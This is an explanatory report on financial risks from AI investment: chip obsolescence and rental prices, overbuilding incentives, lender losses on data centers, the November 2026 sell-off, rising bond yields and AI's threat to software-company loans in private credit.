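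Better software can hurt the owners of old chips if demand does not keep up. If each task needs half the chip time, customers must want twice as many tasks done to keep all the chips busy.

That possibility frightened investors on January 27, 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model close to the best American ones, and said it had spent less than $6 million on computing for the main training run of a related model. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, which cost its shareholders nearly $600 billion, and shares of some electricity producers that hoped to supply data centers fell by an even larger percentage. Nvidia's shares set new records by that summer, and the cloud companies kept raising their spending. No wave of loan defaults followed, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly investors can change their minds than of how data-center loans perform.

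### Does cheaper AI fill the data centers?

The usual reply to the obsolescence argument is that cheaper AI could lead people to use so much more of it that total demand for chips rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in 1865, when he observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. But if the chip time for a given task falls 13-fold, the owners of existing chips are better off only if people want more than 13 times as much work done, or much harder work.

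So far, demand has grown fast enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because an AI developer's spending on computing is partly funded by investors and includes training future models. It can therefore grow for some time without a matching rise in what customers pay. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that prices may have fallen partly because AI companies sell at a loss. He would expect a much flatter curve if the losses were added back.

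Rental prices are a more direct test, because they determine what a lender's collateral can earn. Nvidia said on its November 2026 earnings call that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of its older Hopper chips at twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch, according to the Chinese news brief *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (DoNews, 2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, said that the cost of generating AI output had fallen by nearly 60% since May and that this had increased the use of computing. Nvidia has an interest in stressing such facts, but a doubling of rents on old chips is the opposite of what the obsolescence argument predicts.

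Contract rents for the B300 and its sister chip, the GB300, fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report. SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply, not weaker demand. Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts of computing power to market, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts. New American export rules have also forced the owners of another 300 megawatts to replace their foreign tenants. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips and still rising steeply for large, well-connected ones. Musk has a financial interest in these rents, since SpaceX rents out chips and is also looking for more to rent.

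SpaceX cut the rent it charges for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 older H200 chips from SpaceX, which is now offering them for early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour, 23% below the going rate. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* attributes both reports to SemiAnalysis. But the rental price of the B200, another Blackwell chip, rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour in the last week of November, and prices for older chips rose too, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

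A 10% fall after a rise of more than 60% does not hurt anyone who lent against the chips when they were new. The behavior of tenants is more worrying. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, published a few days later, suggests that some developers had committed to more than they could use. A tenant that sublets at a loss still owes the full rent, so its landlord's lender sees nothing wrong until the tenant runs short of cash.

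SemiAnalysis says five-year contracts had committed nearly all the new chips for most of 2026, so the falling prices apply to a small part of the market. Lenders whose loans are backed by long contracts are safe as long as the tenants can pay. Anthropic's decision shows how the risk returns when a contract ends. Nobody defaulted, but if SpaceX had borrowed assuming the rent would stay the same, it would now have to make up the difference.

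### Why companies might overbuild anyway

Companies may keep building even if they see these risks, because any company that stops alone will fall behind the others. Economists study this with contest models, in which rivals spend money to win a larger share of a prize.

Suppose five firms compete for AI profits worth $5 trillion, and each firm's share of the profits equals its share of the spending. A firm that spends $*x* trillion while its rivals together spend $*X* trillion ends up with 5*x*/(*x* + *X*) − *x* trillion dollars. If each firm spends $0.8 trillion, none can gain by changing its spending alone. Each then wins $1 trillion and keeps $0.2 trillion after subtracting its spending.

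If one firm alone halved its spending, it would win 11% of the profits and keep only $0.16 trillion. If all five did, each would still win a fifth of the profits and keep $0.6 trillion. All five would prefer the second outcome, but none gains by cutting its spending first.

Suppose the five firms spend $4 trillion and the profits then turn out to be half as large as expected, at $2.5 trillion. The sector loses $1.5 trillion instead of gaining $1 trillion.

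This textbook version is harsher than reality because the spending in it produces nothing except a larger share. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, starts from the same idea but adds useful capacity, debt and circular ownership stakes. In its cautious baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount. That rises to about three times when demand responds less to price, so the Jevons question matters here too. If cheaper AI leads to much more use, much of the apparent excess is capacity that people will want.

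BIS warns in its annual report that the sector's net surplus, meaning revenue minus capex and debt service, could turn negative. The warning comes from a contest model by BIS economist Phurich Rungcharoenkitkul, which covers total commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In the model's good case, the companies earn their full expected revenue. The surplus can turn negative in the bad case, where AI is half as productive as the companies expected, some of their partnerships dissolve, and they sell assets in a hurry to pay their debts.

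The result depends on several assumptions:

- Only a few firms will end up dominant, so that part of each firm's spending merely takes business from the others.
- AI hardware is so specialized that few outsiders would buy it in a bust.
- Company accounts, disclosed deals and past technology booms are a good guide to the size of the debts and cross-holdings.

BIS chose the halving of productivity as a scenario, not a forecast. The belief that a few companies will dominate may also be wrong. If a dozen similar models survive, companies have less reason to race, but lower prices might then cause losses instead.

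Losses in the model also wouldn't necessarily lead to defaults. If the sector's surplus is negative, shareholders bear the losses first, and Alphabet or Microsoft could absorb a very large loss without missing a bond payment. The model does give a reason to expect losses at many companies together, since they all made the same bet at the same time.

### A default, step by step

In a simple example, a project costs 10, with 6 spent on chips and 4 on the building and its power connection. The tenant leaves when the owner still owes 5, and the owner cannot find a new tenant. The lender takes over the project and sells the chips for 10% of their cost, or 0.6, and the building with its power connection for 60%, or 2.4. It recovers 3 and loses 2, so its loss given default, the share of the debt it fails to recover, is 40%.

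These prices are assumptions, and lenders have little experience of selling thousands of used AI chips at once. But the contrast between the chips and the building is realistic. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill* notes that data-center shells and new power capacity could be put to other uses, while servers and chips soon become obsolete.

A resale guarantee changes who bears the loss. Suppose the chipmaker guaranteed that the chips would be worth at least 40% of their cost, or 2.4. They sell for 0.6, so the chipmaker pays the 1.8 difference. The lender then recovers 4.8 and loses 0.2, but the total loss is still 2.

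| Case | Chips fetch | Building fetches | Guarantor pays | Lender recovers | Lender loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.0 of 5 | 2.0 (40%) |
| Chips guaranteed at 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 of 5 | 0.2 (4%) |
| Same guarantee, capped at 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 of 5 | 1.0 (20%) |
| No guarantee, chips still scarce | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 4.8 of 5 | 0.2 (4%) |
| No guarantee, tenant leaves earlier | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.0 of 7 | 4.0 (57%) |

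The lender's loss depends heavily on the chip market when the chips are sold. If one tenant fails while chips are scarce, the lender loses little, with or without a guarantee. If many tenants leave in the same year because AI revenue is disappointing across the industry, used chips go on sale all at once and the 10% figure becomes plausible. The lender also has much more to lose if it has received only a few years of payments, which is why an early exit clause can be worth more to a tenant than a discount on the rent.

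### How the losses spread

The project's owner loses its own capital first, and then any guarantor pays. A resale guarantee is risky for a chipmaker because payouts are largest when used chips are cheap, which is also when customers order fewer new ones. Goldman Sachs has estimated that circular deals could account for as much as 15% of Nvidia's expected revenue by 2027, according to Takshashila Institution. Company filings and announcements show large guarantees, including the $105 billion for the Ohio campus. The idea that many guarantees would be called at once is conjecture, and Nvidia is profitable enough to pay a good many of them.

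Contractors could be in trouble before any data-center loan defaults, because their income depends on new construction. Suppose a cloud company has 100 units of capacity and builds 50 more this year to meet demand. If demand grows by 20% next year instead of 50%, the company needs only 30 more units, so its builders lose 40% of their work even though its customers are using more AI than ever. BIS describes the balance sheets of engineering and construction firms as comparatively weak, but a wave of failures among them is a projection.

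The neocloud in the earlier example owned $100 million of chips and owed $70 million against them. If the chips lose 20% of their value, its capital falls from $30 million to $10 million. Lenders who advance 70% of the value would now lend only $56 million. If the old loan falls due then, the neocloud has to find the other $14 million, which is more than its remaining capital.

The obvious way out for a neocloud in financial trouble is to sell chips, but the likely buyers are other neoclouds and cloud companies with the same problem. *The AI investment race* includes such fire sales and concludes that the losses grow with the amount of debt. The paper's network analysis also shows that one firm's failure could spread to others through their shared stakes and contracts, especially if a few firms are at the center of the network. The analysis is a simulation based on disclosed deals, so it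 may miss important links.

A private credit fund's loss depends on how much of its lending is to data centers and how much it has borrowed. The average fund has about 5% of its lending in AI. If all of those loans defaulted and lost 40% of their value, the fund would lose 2% of its loan book, or 4% of its own capital if its loans were twice its capital. On the same assumptions, a specialist fund with 30% of its lending in data centers would lose 24% of its capital. Its investors would probably ask for their money back well before losses reached that level.

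The banks that lend to these funds are well protected. If a fund has borrowed half the money it lends, its loans have to lose half their value before its bank loses anything. Banks are more exposed where they lend directly to developers and financing vehicles or have promised them credit lines. Insurers can come under pressure even without a default. If a rating agency downgrades a data-center bond, regulators generally require an insurer to hold more capital against it, which gives the insurer a reason to sell. The ties among banks, funds and insurers are documented, but how losses would spread among them is conjecture.

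Lenders could lose more than they expect if a borrower has pledged the same asset twice. In the example above, suppose the chips are still scarce and fetch 2.4, but another lender turns out to have an equal claim on them. The first lender gets only 1.2, and its loss rises from 4% to 28%. The BIS warns of double pledging but cites no case of it in AI. A single confirmed case might do a lot of harm, because other lenders would stop to check their own collateral, which would delay funding for sound projects.

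Lenders that lose money on data centers may also lend less to other businesses, which is the larger danger for the rest of the economy. Private credit has become an important source of loans for small and medium-sized companies, which the BIS says account for a large share of job creation. A manufacturer with no connection to AI could then be unable to renew its loan because its lender had lost money on an empty data center.

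## How much damage could falling share prices and rising bond yields do?

Share prices depend on what investors think companies will earn many years from now, so they can fall as soon as investors change their minds about AI, long before any data-center loan goes bad. Bond prices depend mainly on interest rates, which AI could push up even if it succeeds.

### How hopes for AI get into share prices

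A textbook formula values a share at next year's payout divided by *r* − *g*, where *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *g* is the rate at which they expect the payout to grow forever. If the payout is $3, the required return is 8% and the expected growth rate is 5%, the share is worth 3 / 0.03, or $100. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, the share's value falls by a quarter to $75, even though the company's current earnings haven't changed.

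A short boom can matter just as much. Suppose investors expect the payout to grow by 30% in each of the two years after next, and by 5% a year from then on. The share is then worth about $151. If they decide the boom is already over, the share loses a third of its value.

The required return is the yield on safe government bonds plus a risk premium, the extra return that investors want for holding something risky. If investors in the first example had required 10%, the share would have been worth only $60, but the same cut in the growth forecast would have lowered its price by 17% instead of 25%. A smaller risk premium raises share prices and makes them fall further on bad news.

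BIS found that the share prices of large American companies in June 2026 implied long-term earnings growth well above recent historical norms. The implied rate was often higher than some technology firms had achieved even in their short histories of rapid growth, and such growth gets harder as a company matures. The risk premium on the largest American shares had also shrunk markedly since the pandemic, which BIS took as a sign of complacency. These findings partly overlap, since a high price can come from high expected growth or a low required return, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

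Profits have justified some of the optimism. Companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, were on track to report earnings per share nearly 33% higher for the summer of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). That would be the third quarter in a row with growth above 25%. But as in the example of the $151 share, a few years of fast growth can raise a price a great deal, and investors lose heavily if the growth stops sooner than they expected.

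A few companies also make up much of what savers own. On November 23, 2026, Nvidia still had one of the three largest weights in the S&P 500, even though its shares had almost halved in seven weeks. American shares in turn make up about 64% of the MSCI Global index, which many funds around the world follow. If American shares alone fell 20%, a saver in Madrid who had bought one of these funds to spread the risk would lose almost 13%.

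### From share prices to spending

People tend to spend less when their savings lose value, which economists call the wealth effect. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek measured it in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021) by comparing areas of the United States. When share prices rose nationally, jobs and pay in local businesses such as shops and restaurants grew more in areas where residents owned more shares. From that difference, the economists estimated that people change their yearly spending by about 3.2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they gain or lose.

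If American households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a $10 trillion loss would cut spending by $300 billion a year, or about 1% of US GDP. That is roughly half of the economy's growth in a normal year. The total effect would be larger if the restaurants and builders that lost business laid off staff, who would then spend less too.

The damage in November 2026 was far smaller. Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value between early October and November 20. Even if American households had owned every share and the price had never recovered, their spending would have fallen by only $75 billion under the same rule, or about a quarter of 1% of GDP.

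The estimate could be too low in a crisis, because people who fear for their jobs cut spending more than people who have only seen their shares fall for a month. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that 58% of American families owned shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, but the richest tenth hold close to nine-tenths of the total by value. Spending cuts would probably start with travel, restaurants and home renovation, so many of the workers who lost income would own few shares.

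Central banks normally limit such damage by cutting interest rates. In late 2026, traders expected the Fed to raise them because of inflation, which would leave it less room to help.

A drop in spending of 1% of GDP could push a weak economy into recession. That alone would not be a financial crisis, because banks could still lend and payments would still go through.

### The sell-off of November 2026

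Nvidia's shares peaked on October 6, 2026. By November 20 they had fallen 47.5%, while the S&P 500 was down 11.6% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite 17.9%, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026).

The midterm elections set off the worst day for technology shares since the pandemic. Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships, and many of the winners had promised to restrict data centers. On November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and investors lost more than $3 trillion, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese report on Goldman Sachs research. The bank's economists doubted that federal rules would change much, but thought state and local bans could affect about 45% of planned American data-center capacity.

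The following week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal. On November 20, Nvidia fell 14%, the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, and Anthropic, which had begun trading the day before, fell 8.5%. Reuters reported that the US securities regulator was looking into Nvidia's accounting. The week was one of the worst for American shares since 2008.

Then Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. On November 23 the company's shares rose 31.5% and added nearly $1 trillion of value, the largest one-day gain on record for any company, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The S&P 500 recovered just over half of the previous week's loss that day. It has swung since then, and it fell 1.5% on December 4 to close at 7,291.60, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026).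 That was about 6% above its November 20 close but about 7% below its October 6 level.

During the fall, investors were worrying about regulation, borrowing costs and whether they could trust the company at the center of the boom. Weak sales were not the cause. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, and the company raised its forecast that week. The episode is therefore good evidence of how far prices can move before anyone knows whether AI will disappoint, though it is poor evidence that it will. Analysts at Barclays thought the risks would make the buildout "slower and more selective" without ending it.

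The fall was also too short to test the wealth effect, since households rarely change their spending habits over a loss when half of it is recovered the next Monday. It did test whether trouble in AI shares would reach lenders.

### When a fall in shares reaches credit

When a company's assets lose value, the gap between what it owns and what it owes shrinks, and default becomes more likely. A company with assets worth 100 and debts of 20 can lose 40% of its assets' value and still have 60 to cover the 20. If its debts were 70, the same loss would make it insolvent.

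Credit markets followed this pattern closely in November. The spread on investment-grade bonds widened by only 0.11 percentage points while the S&P 500 lost nearly 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). Among companies rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, the spread passed 12 percentage points.

Riskier AI borrowers were in trouble before the worst of the share falls. The neocloud CoreWeave was able to enlarge a bond sale in April, but by mid-October its bonds had fallen steeply and the cost of insuring its debt against default was rising, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). On November 18 those bonds yielded nearly 15%, according to 金融界's *AI泡沫破裂的首张多米诺骨牌* (2026). A company that depends on new loans to buy chips cannot pay that rate for long.

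Highly rated AI companies could still borrow, but had to pay more. Goldman's strategists found that AI companies selling new bonds in early November had to offer about 0.18 percentage points more interest than their existing bonds paid, compared with less than 0.07 points for other borrowers. The five big hyperscalers had sold $67 billion of bonds in the week before the election results. Goldman thought they did so partly because they knew investors might not always be so willing to buy.

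There is less evidence on the short-term markets, where banks and funds borrow from day to day. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said on November 10 that the sell-off was orderly and not a pressing problem, according to 财闻's *英国央行副行长：近期AI股抛售有序 暂不构成紧迫风险* (2026), but the sell-off was at its worst ten days later. Later that month the Bank still planned to lower capital requirements for some British banks, according to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), so it probably did not think the sell-off had hurt them.

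BIS finds that credit spreads usually rise when shares fall, especially for weaker companies, but that large falls in share and credit markets at the same time are rare. Its main examples are the crisis of 2008 and March 2020. In 2008, banks had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage debt that was losing value. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors and companies needed cash so badly that they sold even US government bonds, until the Fed stepped in as a buyer. Both times, many holders had to sell at any price. World share prices also fell 19% after the US tariff announcements of 2025, but the world economy suffered little damage.

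A fall in AI shares would be most dangerous if it forced leveraged investors to sell, or if it lasted so long that AI companies used up the money they had already borrowed. The second risk is growing as AI companies borrow more. Goldman expects hyperscalers to sell about $440 billion of their own bonds in 2027, plus another $300 billion or so of debt for individual projects. Those totals leave out the neoclouds, which would probably be the first to run short of money. A few months without willing lenders could now halt construction, whereas the technology companies of 2021 had enough cash that it would have been only a nuisance.

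### What rising yields do

The 10-year US government bond yielded 5.08% on December 2, 2026, and traders thought the Fed would almost certainly raise its policy rate the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). When yields rise, existing bonds lose value because buyers can earn more interest on new ones. If yields go from 4% to 5%, a 10-year bond that pays 4% loses about 8% of its value and a 30-year bond about 15%. A 100-year bond, the kind Alphabet sold early in 2026, would lose about 20%.

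Rising bond yields also lower share prices, because the return investors require on shares includes the yield on safe bonds. In the first example, a rise in the required return from 8% to 9% would cut the share's value by a quarter, the same loss the cut in expected growth caused.

AI can raise yields in the short run because AI companies compete with governments for the same savings. The change is larger than the companies' bond sales alone. If a company used to put $50 billion a year of spare cash into government bonds and now sells $50 billion a year of its own bonds instead, the balance between lenders and borrowers shifts by $100 billion a year.

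AI companies now borrow enough to matter to bond investors. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chipmakers and data-center operators included, the industry is borrowing more than most governments do in a year. EconoTimes puts AI-related debt issuance in 2026 at $705 billion, about a third of the roughly $2 trillion that the US government borrows each year.

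So far, the evidence that AI companies' borrowing is crowding out governments is weak. Lagarde found no significant effect on government yields in the euro area, where the hyperscalers have sold far fewer bonds than in the United States. BIS attributes the rise in yields earlier in 2026 mostly to the energy shock, higher expected policy rates and worries about government deficits. Hedge funds that sold government bonds to cut their debts may also have contributed. The extra interest that AI companies pay on new bonds suggests that they are mainly crowding out one another. They could start to crowd out governments in 2027 if they borrow as much as Goldman expects while governments keep running large deficits.

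### Would expected success raise interest rates?

Interest rates might also rise because people expect AI to become much more powerful. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up economic growth or threatens human survival.

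People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and many would rather borrow. People who think they may not be alive by then also have less reason to save. Either way, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise until lending and borrowing balance.

A standard formula for this balance is *r* = *ρ* + *γg*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If people came to expect 5% growth, the rate would be 6%. A 1% yearly chance of human extinction would add about another percentage point.

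If yields on government bonds rose from 4% to 7%, a 10-year bond would lose about 21% of its value and a 30-year bond about 37%. The government would still make every payment, but a bank or insurer that had to sell early would take the loss, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its long-term bonds in 2023, shortly before it failed.

Some writers have used the same reasoning to infer what investors expect. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued that if investors expected AI that could replace most human work, interest rates would be high, and share prices would be high for AI companies and low for companies that AI could replace. It concluded that investors thought such AI unlikely.

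Yields are much higher now, and investors have marked down some software companies for fear of AI, which suggests they have changed their minds. The 5.08% yield is weak evidence of this, though, because it includes compensation for inflation. The BIS noted in June 2026 that real short-term rates had fallen, since inflation was rising faster than policy rates. Yields on long-term inflation-linked bonds would be better evidence, although government deficits affect those too.

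The theory also leaves out people who expect AI to take their jobs. They have good reason to save more, which would push interest rates down. If AI's gains went mostly to people who already save a large part of their income, rates might rise less than the formula predicts, or not at all.

### When shares and bonds fall together

Government bonds usually protect investors when shares fall, because central banks cut interest rates and frightened investors buy safe assets. Whether bonds would offer that protection in an AI sell-off depends on what caused it.

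| What happens | AI companies' shares | Government bonds | Borrowers who must refinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointment, low inflation | Fall | Rise as interest rates fall | Strong ones pay less, weak ones may find no lender |
| Disappointment, high inflation | Fall | Give little protection, or fall | Pay more, and weak ones may default |
| AI succeeds and investors expect much faster growth | Probably rise | Fall as real rates rise | Pay more, even if AI does not help them |

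Late 2026 resembled the second case more than the first. On November 16, as AI shares fell sharply, traders still considered a December rate increase nearly certain, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). Investors who held government bonds as insurance against an AI bust could not count on the Fed to raise the bonds' value.

Higher interest rates also affect households and companies outside the AI industry. According to 中财网's account of the Bank of England's report, about 6.5 million British households face higher mortgage payments over the next three years. Their debt burdens are lower than before the 2008 crisis, so most should cope.

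Companies with floating-rate loans have less time to adjust, because their interest bills rise soon after the central bank raises rates. Leveraged loans are mostly floating-rate loans to companies that already owe a lot. JPMorgan expects the default rate on these loans to rise from 1.96% in October 2026 to 4.5% in 2027. It expects the default rate on high-yield bonds, most of which pay a fixed rate, to rise only from 2.63% to 2.75%. Many of the leveraged loans went to software companies, which could lose customers to AI just as their interest bills go up.

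## What happens to lenders when AI undercuts software companies?

Loans to software companies are the clearest case of disruption, because better AI is itself the bad news for the lender.

### Why software looked safe

Most business software companies sell subscriptions, known as software as a service. Customers typically pay a regular fee for each employee who uses the product. Switching products means moving years of records and retraining staff, so most customers renew. The companies also have high profit margins and need little capital, which made their cash flow among the most reliable of the past decade, according to the BIS bulletin *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026).

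Software companies' reliable cash flow appealed to buyout firms, which buy companies partly with borrowed money that the companies then have to repay. In 2021 interest rates were very low and private credit funds had raised a lot of money to lend, so software buyouts boomed. Some lenders based loans on a company's subscription revenue because the company had little or no profit (Vukelj, *Private Credit*, 2026). Private credit loans to subscription software companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion by the end of 2025, when they made up 19% of all direct loans, according to BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026).

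A software company's main assets are its code and customer contracts, which lose value for the same reasons that the company fails. Its lender has no building or power connection to sell instead.

### How AI threatens subscriptions

An AI system can replace a software product outright, for example by reviewing contracts that a customer used to check with legal software. It can also reduce the number of people who need the product. If a company replaces 40 of its 100 salespeople with AI agents, it needs only 60 subscriptions to its sales software. Analysts call this seat compression.

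Customers can also have AI write the software they used to rent, and new competitors can build rival products cheaply. An established company can add AI to its product and keep its customers, but it may have to charge them less. AI can most directly replace general tools for tasks such as office productivity and automation. Avalos and colleagues estimate that makers of these tools received about three-quarters of the software lending by business development companies (BDCs), the American funds that lend to smaller firms.

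Small losses of revenue sharply reduce a software company's earnings, because most of its costs stay the same when customers leave. Suppose a company has revenue of 300 and costs of 200, so it earns 100. If it loses 5% of its subscriptions and cuts its price by 5%, its revenue drops to about 271 and, unless it cuts costs, its earnings fall to about 71.

### The sell-off of early 2026

Software shares had been falling behind other technology shares since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The decline sped up in early 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, and then added tools for legal, sales and marketing tasks. A fund that tracks American software shares lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, according to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026). On February 3, investors sold shares in legal and data companies first, then in software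 companies of all kinds.

By February 5, the S&P 500 software and services index was on track for a loss of more than $950 billion in market value since January 28 (Singh, *U.S. software shares extend declines on mounting fears over AI disruption*). The sector had trailed the S&P 500 by nearly 24 percentage points over three months, one of the widest gaps in three decades (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets*, 2026).

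Besides the new products, Singh points to forced selling by investors who had borrowed to trade, and to worries about Alphabet's plan to nearly double its capital spending. Oracle, which lost almost half its value between late October and February 5, sells software but is also spending heavily on data centers. Its fall may have had as much to do with fear that the data centers would earn too little as with fear that AI would undercut its software.

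The S&P index fell more than 26% from late January to its lowest point in April, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). BIS reports that software shares fell almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added.

The shares began to recover in late June, and by October 6 the index was up 5% for the year. When technology shares plunged in November, chipmakers fared worst and software held up fairly well. By late November the S&P 500's software and chip groups were both slightly down for the year, software by less, according to a *Financial Times* article by Emily Herbert (2026), published in Arabic by the newspaper Al Bayan. A Deutsche Bank strategist told Herbert that investors now saw chipmakers the way they had seen software companies six to nine months earlier, and that their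 fear had shifted from disruption to disappointment.

The recovery was uneven. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72% and 89% for the year, while Salesforce and Adobe had lost more than 30% and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had lost 58%.

### How a lower valuation reaches a lender

Private credit funds lend mainly to mid-sized software companies, few of which have listed shares. A fall in the S&P index lowers the price a buyer would pay for a company like these, though it doesn't stop them from paying interest. Lenders depend on that price if a borrower can't repay.

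Suppose a buyout firm owns a software company that earns 100 a year before interest and taxes. Buyers value such companies at 20 times earnings, so it is worth 2,000. The company owes 700, or 35% of its value, at 10% interest, so it pays 70 a year in interest.

| Case | Earnings | Multiple | Company's value | Debt as share of value | Interest as share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 35% | 70% |
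| Only earnings fall | 70 | 20 | 1,400 | 50% | 100% |
| Only the multiple falls | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 70% | 70% |
| Both fall | 70 | 10 | 700 | 100% | 100% |

A sale of the company still covers the loan if only its earnings fall or only the price buyers will pay per dollar of earnings falls. AI progress could easily lower both, because it takes customers away now and makes buyers doubt that the remaining earnings will last. If both fall, the owner's stake drops from 1,300 to nothing. The company can still pay the interest, but it has no money left for the new products it would need to compete with AI, and it would probably cut staff.

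The company might not default until the loan falls due. Lenders to small companies have become more careful. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports that the median new loan in 2026 is 3.8 times yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, down from 4.6 times for loans made in 2021 and earlier. At four times earnings, a new lender would provide 280, and the owner would have to put in the other 420 to repay the old loan. The owner would then hold a company worth 700 with 280 of debt, a stake worth the same 420 it had just put in, so it would gain nothing by paying.

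The existing lender can take over the company or give it more time. Vukelj describes several large software companies that recently extended their loans, including the security firm Proofpoint, which extended $4.3 billion. A lender can also let the borrower add interest to the debt instead of paying cash, in which case the 700 would grow to 847 in two years. This avoids a needless bankruptcy if earnings recover, but if they don't, the lender has a larger loan to a company worth no more than before.

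### What the loans show so far

Business development companies (BDCs) have to report every loan each quarter, so they offer the clearest view of private credit. They had lent about $115 billion to software companies by the end of 2025, around a fifth of their lending, according to Avalos and colleagues. Fischer, in *Private Credit Software Exposure Hits 32% in Octus' Q1'26 BDC Portfolio Analysis*, counted borrower by borrower and got a much higher share. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of software, since a company that sells billing systems to hospitals could count as software or as healthcare.

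About 60% of BDCs' software lending goes to borrowers with seven or more BDC lenders, up from under 10% in 2015. One borrower's failure would therefore affect many funds at once, although if losses were spread evenly across the loans, the ten largest lenders would bear more than half of them. Lenders did not charge software companies extra for the risk. By late 2025 these companies paid about the same credit spread as other borrowers, and spreads had narrowed for both groups.

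Less than 1% of BDCs' software loans were behind on payments at the end of 2025, a smaller share than for their other loans. But a company can lose customers for some time before it misses a payment.

Later figures are worse, though AI does not seem to be the main reason. Private credit defaults rose from 0.8% of outstanding principal in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.5% in the third, according to data from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey that Noto reports. The bank counts broken loan conditions as well as missed payments, and broken conditions accounted for about 98% of the increase. Lenders often respond to these by waiving or changing the condition. Healthcare companies had the highest default rate, 4.6%, largely because they had borrowed too much to buy other companies.

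At the end of March, about 538 of the roughly 5,000 companies in BDC portfolios showed credit stress, and software companies were the largest group of those, according to Chronograph's *Exploring AI's Implications for Software Exposures in Direct Lending*. Software would probably be the largest group even if it were no riskier than other industries, because the funds have lent so much to it.

KSL's *Private credit roundup* reports that software loans that no longer earn interest made up only 0.6% of the portfolio at cost, and 0.1% at current value, at Blue Owl Technology Finance, a large lender to the industry. These figures suggest that the manager expects to recover only about a sixth of the money. The loans are too few and the rounding too coarse for a reliable estimate, but it fits the idea that lenders recover little when software companies fail.

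New lenders to software companies have become scarce. Software's share of private credit lending for buyouts fell from 22% in 2025 to 15% in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Terms now vary widely. An expense-management software company paid 6.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate, while a merger of two sales-software companies got financing at 4.75 points over.

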